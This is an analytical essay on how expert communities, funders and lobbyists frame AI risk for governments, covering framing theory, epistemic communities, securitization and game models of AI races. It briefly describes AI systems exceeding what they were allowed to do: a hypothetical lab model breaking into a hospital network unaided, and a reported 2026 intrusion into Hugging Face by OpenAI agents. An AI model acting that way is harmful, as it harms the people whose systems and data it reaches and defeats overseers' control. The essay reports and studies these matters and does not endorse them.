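# How expert communities shape what governments believe about AI risk, and when their framing helps or backfires

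## Who warns governments about AI, and what a frame does

Few ministers or legislators can judge for themselves how dangerous an AI system is, so they rely on people who can, or who say they can. These people and the institutes and funders behind them make up expert communities, which are groups that seek a hearing on the basis of recognised knowledge of a subject. Their warnings differ in kind. One adviser describes AI as a threat to the human species, another as a technology that a rival state may master first, another as a tool for criminals, and another as a system that already treats job applicants unfairly. Each description makes some laws seem more suitable than others. Some descriptions may even hasten what the adviser fears, for instance by persuading a government that it has to hurry.

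### The groups

University researchers began organising more than a decade ago. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark. Two years later, a meeting at Asilomar in California produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and by 2020 members of the field had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. Their most official outlet now is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and states that the report endorses no particular policy. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn that people may lose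 control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of inflated claims about AI.

Leaders of AI laboratories know things about their systems that nobody else knows, and they have a large stake in what governments do with that information. Several signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and they also lobby. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November midterms.

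This money funds opposing sides of the debate over AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, though he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes restrictive AI rules. OpenAI called the gift personal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to the opposing network, Public First, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Some laboratory staff fund a third group, Guardrails Alliance, which tries to make AI-industry money a political liability for candidates.

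Security think tanks and the scholars around them often approach AI as an earlier generation approached nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this writing and finds that it includes entire national-security strategies. These strategies cover national competitiveness, keeping dangerous systems away from rogue actors, and protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

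Civil-rights scholars start from harms that people already suffer, such as a biased system that damages someone's credit score or chance of a job. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the dispute between these scholars and the researchers who fear uncontrollable AI. The scholars complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present victims, and the researchers reply that their critics dismiss catastrophe without an argument. But Bristow and colleagues consider the two-camp picture a caricature, because people on both sides support many of the same policy proposals and because it leaves out security professionals, open-source developers, venture capitalists and most people outside the rich countries.

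Commentators and campaigners carry these views to the public. Campaign groups such as PauseAI demand a halt to the most advanced AI development. Some commentators are sceptical of the whole idea of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement now funds some of the coverage, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026).

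A few donors pay for much of the rest. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They work closely with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Those causes include AI governance, and its *Request for Proposals* offers grants for work on catastrophic risk, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. Civil-rights and labour groups have patrons too. A coalition of funders is putting $500 million behind AI in the public interest, according to AP's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, plans to spend at least $1 billion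 in 2026 on health, jobs and "AI resilience", according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). These sums cover different things, so they can't be compared directly. Researchers who already fear extinction also look for donors who share that fear, so the funding alone doesn't show that donors buy opinions.

The groups overlap heavily. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary student who reads about superintelligence in a campus club, takes a job building language models, and then notices that the club's ideas have reached policymakers. It argues that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions bind such people into one community, whose members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who consults a laboratory, a professor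 and a think tank may therefore hear the same opinion from all three.

### What a frame is

When experts give officials facts, they also give them a way of interpreting those facts. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in order to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Most later work on framing builds on this definition. His example is the Cold War, when American news reports presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, judged them to be atheistic aggressors and offered American support for the other side as the solution.

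An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how strong the effect can be. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option when it was described this way.

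For AI policy, a useful definition of a frame has four parts: who is threatened, by what, with what remedy, and under whose authority. Authority replaces the moral judgement in Entman's definition because much in government depends on which office handles an issue. Research on public opinion supports making authority a separate part. *How Citizens Think about National Issues* distinguishes responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it, and tests this distinction on poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. A citizen can blame one party for a danger and expect another to deal with it.

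Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader, since readers have their own beliefs and may not adopt the frame. This applies to every study of official documents.

### One finding, four policies

Suppose a laboratory tests its newest model on a copy of a hospital group's computer network, and the model breaks in and reaches the patient records without human help. Nobody disputes the result, but the four advisers who brief the government on it each frame it differently.

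| Frame | Who is threatened | By what | Remedy | Under whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | People everywhere | The model's successors, if nobody can control them | A shared limit on training stronger models, with inspection | States acting together, by treaty |
| Race | The nation | A rival state that builds a better model first | Faster development, more chips and power stations, fewer rules | The head of government and the defence ministry |
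| Misuse-security | The state and the networks it depends on | Criminals, terrorists or spies who get hold of the model | Tests before release, restricted access, guarded weights | Security agencies and a government testing institute |
| Present-harms | Patients whose records leak | Companies that release the tool, and hospitals that leave the door open | Liability, privacy duties, compensation | Regulators and courts |

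The advisers disagree most clearly about the next model. In the humanity frame, the laboratory should not train it until other countries accept the same limit, so the government needs to talk to its rival. In the race frame, the laboratory should train it as soon as possible, and the break-in is a welcome sign of the nation's strength. The misuse-security adviser does not object to training it but wants to control who can use it. An adviser on present harms would ask what happens to the patients, which the other three briefings may not mention.

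Officials do mix frames. In October 2026 the US government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Cybersecurity and biosecurity belong mostly to the misuse-security frame, while worry about control comes from the humanity frame. Officials who mix frames still have to make decisions, and they may fund only one of the remedies.

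The race frame and the misuse-security frame are the easiest to confuse, because advisers who use either one talk about national security. They can both support guarding model weights, which hinders a thief who wants to attack a hospital and also a rival state that wants to catch up. But if the government holds a model back for three months of tests, the misuse-security adviser sees time for hospitals to repair their defences, while the race adviser sees time lost to the rival.

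*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because any rule then seems to help the enemy. An expert's warning about hackers could therefore be used to justify removing the tests that the expert asked for. Many experts also consider the race itself a danger. The list of AI risks that 272 experts rated for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes competition between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

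### What counts as help, and what counts as backfire

Warners tend to claim success when people listen. That is a low bar, and four measures give a better check.

- Attention: hearings, speeches and bills on the danger. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current US Congress, about half of them aimed at mitigating harms. A bill that never passes still adds to the count.
- Institutions: a new body with staff, a budget and access to the systems it has to judge.
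- Binding rules: duties that a court or regulator can enforce. The accord that Brockman signed fails here, since it is voluntary.
- Change in the danger itself: in the hospital example, fewer successful break-ins, or fewer people able to attempt one.

The last measure matters most and is the hardest to assess, especially for a catastrophe that has not happened. The other three are proxies for it and can mislead, because a government could hold hearings, open an institute and pass a law while every laboratory trained more dangerous models than before.

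A warning helps if it moves these measures towards protection, compared with what would have happened without it. It backfires if it raises the chance of the harm it describes or lowers the chance of a remedy. A warning that everyone ignores has failed, but it hasn't backfired. Each frame is fairly judged by the harm its own advocates name. If advisers who warn about losing an AI race persuade their government to speed up, and the rival speeds up in response and leaves their nation less safe, the warning has backfired by the advisers' own standard.

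Critics often say that warnings about AI backfire. Bristow and colleagues report the claim that talk of extinction serves technology companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors and steering lawmakers away from copyright and surveillance. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that such talk persuades lawmakers because decades of science fiction have prepared them for it, and that it leads people to trust brittle systems too much. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that an attack that PauseAI condemned may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition.

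These are hypotheses, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows how to test one. It breaks the complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms into separate effects, then examines whether each one occurs and whether extinction talk causes it. For example, technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but lawmakers would probably invite them to testify even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, because these executives run some of the richest companies in the world.

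### Why influence is hard to prove

The 2026 midterms show how win counts can mislead about influence. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while 10 of Public First's 17 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, and Gage finds that it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. All eleven targets of two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost, though that count includes one man twice. Most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Even the Center for AI Safety, which had good reason to claim a mandate,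 calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

It is hard to tell how much expert advice changes what governments believe, because officials pick their advisers and tend to pick people who already agree with them. When an adviser tells a minister what the minister already thinks, the resulting policy may match the advice without being caused by it. Advisory bodies and governments may also share staff. Eight of the thirteen people in the secretariat for the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. If British policy later resembles the report, the report could have influenced the government, the government could have influenced the report, or both.

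Events make advisers' influence even harder to measure, because they change the views of advisers and officials at the same time. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A government that tightened its rules that autumn might have been responding to years of warnings or just to the break-in. Advisers also adjust their message to what officials want to hear, so the match between advice and policy overstates their influence.

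A bipartisan group of US senators published an AI roadmap that made headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on safeguarding against risks. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) reads that section as a sign of the community's political relevance. It may be, but the senators could have thought of the risks themselves. The evidence is stronger when an official names the source in advance, as when EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager indicated that forthcoming AI regulation would rest on guidelines that expert advisers had written. Even then, the advice may not have changed the decision, since politicians like to cite experts for decisions they would have made anyway.

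No single method overcomes all of these problems. Theories and game models show how and when a warning could help or backfire, but not whether one did. Past cases such as nuclear weapons and the ozone layer can be followed from warning to outcome, but they involve technologies that differ from AI. For AI policy itself, researchers can use process tracing, which reconstructs the steps to a decision from documents, dates and testimony. It can show who said what before an official acted, and can sometimes rule out a rival explanation. Studies of official texts show which frames governments use, and interviews show what officials believe influenced them, which may differ from what did. Experiments come closest to proving cause because researchers randomly assign people to read different warnings, but they usually measure opinions or clicks minutes later rather than effects on law.

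## Theories of how experts move governments

Political scientists have several explanations of how experts who hold no office can change what a government does, and they disagree about what the experts contribute. Peter Haas emphasizes an understanding of cause and effect, John Kingdon emphasizes a proposal that is ready when politicians want one, and securitization theorists emphasize a claim that something will be destroyed unless someone acts. Each explanation implies a different way for a warning to go wrong.

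### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, Haas (1992) argues that states often do not know what they want on technical subjects, contrary to what most theories of international politics assume. Officials lack the information to assess their situation, or the general knowledge to predict where each option would lead. States also have more of these subjects to deal with than they used to. By Haas's count, the average country had about 12 ministries in 1950 and nearly 18 in 1975.

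Experts' influence begins with this uncertainty. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, so they often look for help only after a shock. A shock also disrupts ordinary politics, because leaders cannot tell who their allies will be or which position will keep them in power.

A network of specialists then explains what causes the problem, what else it affects, and who would gain or lose from each response. Officials who accept the explanation may discover a national interest they had not recognized. Finally, members of the network take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where they help draft the options politicians choose from and can leave out those they think unworkable. Their influence can then outlast the crisis, and it can spread to other countries if a persuaded government persuades others.

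Cross (2013) retells the example of trade in services in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. At first, governments did not discuss services as part of trade, and they thought opening these markets was risky. A network of services experts convinced them that the public would benefit, and governments brought services into the talks on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Once governments had accepted the idea, the experts' influence declined.

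Haas calls such a network an epistemic community only if its members share motivating values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Members of an interest group share values and aims but need not agree on causes. Haas expects an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines its theory. Members of a profession share knowledge but not necessarily values. Economists are a profession, for example, while Keynesian economists may be an epistemic community.

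To influence governments, experts have to agree with one another and win posts with some bureaucratic power, and officials have to be uncertain and have few fixed views. It also helps if the subject is remote from high politics. When experts split into factions, Haas writes, governments tend to settle the matter on political grounds. The experts' theory also has to show that cooperation would bring joint gains. In talks on international commodity trade, new research indicated that it would not, and the talks collapsed.

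Cross adds that a community's policy aims must come from its expertise, because officials stop deferring to experts who seem to have another motive. *Activism by the AI Community* takes five conditions for influence from her work and applies them to AI researchers:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- Respected numbers exist, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions.
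- The experts get involved early, or while the work is still technical.
- They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

*Activism by the AI Community* concluded in 2020 that AI researchers largely met these conditions. It also predicted that their window for influence would shrink as the terms of debate hardened and the subject became more political. The campaign money of 2026 suggests that the subject did become more political.

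### One community of AI experts, or several?

AI experts as a whole do not pass Haas's test. They disagree about causes as well as about whether AI will be good or bad for humanity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from sceptics who doubt that it can or will. It traces the dispute to different views of history and technological change, which technical knowledge cannot settle. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has said he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

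Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) examines why some scholars work on AI's near-term effects and others on its long-term effects. One likely reason is that they accept different kinds of data and argument as evidence that a risk is plausible. For example, a scholar who requires evidence of measured harm to identifiable people will not accept even a careful thought experiment about a future system.

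*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. In its survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that catastrophic risks should be taken seriously, though this is a weak claim that people can accept while wanting opposite laws. Many did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research, and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources. Experts who were more familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned, which suggests that sceptics may not have read the literature, but it may also be that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

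AI researchers are better described as a profession containing several epistemic communities. The researchers who fear losing control of AI come closest to Haas's definition. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how closely they are connected. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study and also describes their shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These features make the group effective, but they also risk creating a monoculture whose members stop noticing objections that outsiders would raise. Scholars of present harms plausibly form another community, because they have their own theory of causes and policy project.

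Experts can influence governments even when they disagree with each other. Adler (1992) found that the American arms control experts whose ideas became the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union were split into several factions that shared some ground against common rivals. AI experts may also need only partial agreement. They could jointly press for AI systems to be tested before release without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

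### Policy windows

Kingdon's theory, set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), gives experts a humbler role. He studied how subjects reach the US federal government's agenda and described three mostly independent streams. The first is problems, which officials notice after a disaster or an alarming statistic. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and revise for years, sometimes before anyone is interested. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the national mood.

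A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift. It usually closes soon, because attention moves elsewhere or politicians feel they have already done something. Kingdon calls the people who use these openings "policy entrepreneurs". They put their time and reputation behind a favourite proposal, keep it ready, and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

Suppose the hospital break-in imagined earlier happened outside the laboratory, and legislators wanted a bill within a month. An adviser who had already drafted a bill on model testing would be in a much better position than a researcher who understood the attack perfectly but had drafted nothing. So would a company with a plan for subsidised data centres, even if the plan did not fit the problem well, as long as the company could argue that hospitals needed American AI to defend them.

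Haas thinks a shock makes officials look for an explanation, while Kingdon thinks it makes them look for a proposal to pass. Haas allows for Kingdon's version, since he acknowledges a school of thought in which leaders accept only advice that serves their existing aims.

### Securitization, macrosecuritization and riskification

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the best-known members of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as a status that people give to an issue by talking about it in a certain way. The theory has five parts:

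- A speaker with some authority makes the claim.
- The claim names a threat to survival.
- It names a referent object, the thing to be protected.
- An audience has to accept the claim.
- Acceptance justifies exceptional measures, which ordinary politics would not allow.

The speaker has made only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), stresses that the audience must both believe in the threat and tolerate the proposed measures. If a legislature agreed that AI could kill millions but refused to let the defence ministry run the laboratories, the securitization would have failed.

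Securitisation theory leaves aside whether a threat is real. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* explains that, under the theory, an issue can become a security problem without purely material grounds. A real threat can also exist without being a security issue, as would be the case if an asteroid were heading for Earth and nobody had mentioned it.

States are the usual referent objects, for reasons the Copenhagen School gives in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009). States and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect individuals, or the whole international system, has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver introduce the term macrosecuritization for cases in which the referent object is larger than a state. The Cold War is the standard example, because each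 side claimed to defend a way of life for the whole world, and people understood many smaller conflicts in terms of that claim. The political scientist Nathan Sears later tested the idea on past dangers to humankind.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that presenting an issue as a risk works differently from presenting it as a threat. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy missile, while a risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible, such as a badly designed early-warning system. Speakers who present an issue as a threat are therefore asking for emergency action, and those who present it as a risk are asking for long-term precaution, such as monitoring, safety margins and rules that stay in place for decades. Corry developed the distinction by re-examining claims that climate change had become a security issue.

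### Two sentences taken apart

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement whose signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

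| Part | 2023 statement | 2024 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | AI researchers and company heads | A commission that Congress created |
| Threat | AI, by a route left open | A rival that gets AGI first, implied by "racing" |
| Referent object | Humankind | The United States |
| Audience | Nobody in particular, though "global" suggests all governments | Congress |
| Measures | "Mitigating", with no details | A state-funded crash programme |

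The 2023 statement is a move towards macrosecuritization, since extinction threatens everybody. But its vocabulary comes largely from riskification. The signatories wrote of mitigating a "risk" and compared it to pandemics, which governments manage mostly through precautions such as monitoring and stockpiles. They also compared it to nuclear war, which suggests hostile states and emergency powers, so readers could choose the comparison they preferred. Fisher and Severini quote the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who responded within two weeks. He left out pandemics and changed "risk" to "threat", saying that scientists had declared AI an "existential threat" on a par with nuclear war.

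The signatories also gave no account of how AI would cause extinction. This probably helped them gather so many names, because people with different theories could sign. But they showed only that they shared a concern, not that they shared a causal belief, which in Haas's terms makes them a coalition rather than an epistemic community. In Kingdon's terms, they raised a problem and left the proposal to others.

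The commission's recommendation has a clearer structure. It names a body with the power to act, a thing to fund, and a historical model that Americans remember as a success. It doesn't need to name the enemy, because a race implies a rival. The link between threat and remedy is its weak point, since the recommendation makes sense only if getting AGI first would make the United States safer, and AI experts disagree about whether it would. Securitization theory can explain why the claim might persuade Congress, but it can't establish whether the claim is true.

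### Whether incentives decide and words follow

A sceptic could accept this analysis of the two sentences and still think the wording makes no difference. On this view, states race because AI promises wealth and military power, firms lobby for whatever is profitable, and both then pick a frame that makes their choice look principled. Kalish (2025) comes close to this conclusion in *Existential Risk*, a thesis comparing the AI safety movements in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. It finds that the movements had many features of an epistemic community but no lasting influence on policy. Kalish blames great-power competition, which pushed expert advice aside when it conflicted with what states thought they needed. Haas himself says power limits how far expert preferences can shape what states do.

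People who describe AI as a security matter often have something to gain from it, and Leicht sets out their likely motives in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. Leading laboratories would gain protection from new competitors, who would struggle to match the laboratories' security and government ties. Defence contractors would gain long contracts. Even safety advocates have a motive, because Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product may accept rules for a strategic one.

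Leicht, writing early in Donald Trump's second term, also found that the talk had so far changed little. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht thought the reasons were material. Private investors were already paying for AI progress, competition among American firms was working well, and a government takeover would be expensive and unpopular with Trump's allies in the technology industry. This evidence supports the sceptic, but it predates the Super Intelligence Force and many other developments.

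But words do play a role in Leicht's main argument. When prominent people predict that national security agencies will take over AI, policy groups rewrite their proposals in security language so as not to be left out. Funding and policy drafts follow, and officials then receive many security proposals. The prediction helps make itself true by changing the incentives of everyone who believes it. This mechanism is plausible, but Leicht doesn't measure it, and he admits that AI may simply matter more to national security than he thinks.

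A more basic problem with the sceptic's view is that officials can't work out what to do from their incentives alone. A president who wants a secure country has to know whether faster AI development would make it more or less secure, and he will probably have to ask someone. Haas expects experts to matter when officials face this kind of uncertainty. The services case seems to support him, since governments gave up a settled preference for protection, although a sceptic would want to know which exporters stood to gain.

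Haas's own method would be a fair test. It compares countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and looks at policy before, during and after its activity. For AI, the comparisons made so far are hard to explain with theories based on language. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the EU and China and finds similar rhetoric about AI risk but very different policies. It concludes that securitization explains well why AI reached the security agenda, but explains much less about what governments do afterwards. Institutions explain much of that later action. In China, for example, officials treat AI risks as threats to social stability and national development, which leads to regulation centred on the state.

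I don't think this evidence settles which theory is right, but incentives probably rule out many policies, and experts have most influence over the choice among the rest.

 Their influence should therefore be greatest early on, before budgets and careers depend on one answer.

Powerful states can also invoke humanity to serve their own ends. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's proposal that governments should treat the survival of humankind as a security goal. They point out that somebody has to decide who counts as humanity, what endangers it, and which emergency measures are acceptable. Existing powers are best placed to make these decisions, so a "global security elite" could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Hobson and Corry are wary because violence has been committed in the name of civilisation before. In the case of AI, a government could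 justify a race to AGI by claiming that, for everyone's sake, it must build AGI first and prevent others from building it.

Hobson and Corry describe a danger but do not show that it has happened. They also agree that some hazards cross every border, which national security is poorly suited to address. Their argument is a reason to ask, before supporting a global limit on AI, who would enforce it and who could refuse it.

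### When each theory expects a warning to backfire

In Haas's theory, experts get their power from agreeing with one another, but that agreement is also dangerous. He studies whether experts influence policy and accepts that their consensus may be false. He also notes that people who sincerely want to serve the common good can cause serious harm, and cites Stephen Van Evera's work on how a widespread belief in the advantages of attacking first helped bring about the First World War. A warning should therefore be most likely to backfire when a small, united group advises a frightened government and nobody outside the group can check its claims. Open disagreement reduces experts' influence, but it also makes it harder for one mistake to become policy.

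Under Kingdon's theory, expert warnings can backfire when they come without a proposal. If experts frighten a government but have no legislation ready for it to pass, someone else will, and may want the opposite of what the experts want. A law passed after a scare is a sign of this if it closely resembles drafts written before the scare for another purpose.

Securitization can backfire even when experts get the attention they wanted, because it could end their influence. Leicht expects secrecy to shut them out, since officials can dismiss any critic who has not seen the classified evidence. He also thinks securitization is irreversible, because agencies keep their budgets and contractors keep their contracts.

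The main risk of macrosecuritization is that the audience changes the referent object, the thing said to be under threat. When experts warn that AI endangers humankind, officials, who answer to one nation, may take this as a warning about their own country. Buzan and Wæver's reasoning suggests this is likely, because a rival state is a much more familiar threat than a technology. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues that security language had a similar effect on climate change, turning a common problem into a matter of national interest and hindering joint action. For AI, this reasoning predicts that warnings about extinction will backfire most often where a government already sees another state as a rival.

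Riskification gives a government no enemy to race against, so it should be the least likely to start an arms race. But precaution is slow and dull, and an adviser who can name an enemy may win the argument. Riskification can also lead to excessive controls. These have no natural end, because the conditions that make harm possible never entirely disappear, even when a particular threat passes. Hobson and Corry see this danger in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads from the mere possibility of a catastrophic invention to surveillance of the whole planet.

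## Game models of how belief in a race can start one

A government that expects a rival to race for superintelligence may start racing itself, and its preparations may then persuade the rival to do the same. Buzan and Wæver's reasoning suggests that officials find rival states easy to fear, but it can't show how much fear is enough to change a decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show this under stated assumptions.

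### How advice can tip a decision

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. A state's payoff, which stands for how much its government values the outcome, depends on both choices:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both states like mutual restraint best, so neither has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets the worst result, so before holding back it has to be fairly sure the other will too. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if p is above 2/3.

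Suppose a president's advisers put p at 0.7. Restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the state holds back. New advisers then put p at 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the state races, although nothing about the rival has changed. The rival sees the new data centres, lowers its own estimate, and races too. Both states end up with 2 instead of 4. The new advisers seem to have been right, and nobody can easily show that the rival would otherwise have held back.

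If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now the better choice whether the rival holds back (5 versus 4) or races (2 versus 0), even though both states would be better off if neither raced. Reassuring the president about the rival's intentions is useless here, because racing is the better choice whatever the president believes the rival will do.

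Experts can therefore influence a government by changing its estimate of the rival's intentions or by changing the payoffs. They can change the payoffs, for instance, by claiming that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. The next table shows how several such claims affect the example. Mutual restraint has a payoff of 4 in every row.

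| What the government believes | Racing alone | Both racing | Restraint alone | Restraint is better if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original game | 3 | 2 | 0 | above 67% |
| A rival that won would dominate us for good | 3 | 2 | −2 | above 80% |
| The winner gains a decisive advantage | 5 | 2 | 0 | never high enough |
| Any racing risks a disaster that costs both sides 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | above 50% |
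| Any racing risks that disaster, but a lone racer also gains 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | never high enough |
| Disaster is likely only if both race | 3 | −1 | 0 | anything at all |

The fourth and fifth rows show how a warning about extinction can help or backfire. If officials hear only that AI is dangerous, they need less trust in the rival to choose restraint. But an AI that could wipe out humanity could probably also win a war. Officials who draw that inference see more value in racing while the rival holds back, and the same warning, even if it is accurate, then makes racing the better choice.

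### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the current rivalry over language models. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

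A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can be higher when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to accept more danger for a better chance of winning. A team that knows nothing can only consider its average chances, and on average a slightly better chance of winning isn't worth the extra danger.

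When both teams know everything, the leader cuts its precautions until the follower no longer gains by cutting further. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk. Telling a government that its rival is close behind could therefore be dangerous even if true.

Enmity between teams also raises the risk, and the race frame plausibly increases enmity. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 in the same example, the risk falls from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they also know each other's. Adding teams usually raises the risk too.

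The case for ignorance has limits. Armstrong and colleagues found that full information can be safer than partial information when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. Teams in their model also can't decline to race, so the model can't show whether an agreement to stop would hold.

An agreement to slow down may depend on the same information that makes an unrestrained race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. These results seem compatible, because news that a rival is close makes a racing leader hurry, but two sides that want to slow down together each need to see what the other is doing.

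### The case that racing defeats itself

The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race.

If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rival did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Hiding the project would be very hard at the necessary scale. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and would leave no time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because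 a rival that can no longer keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

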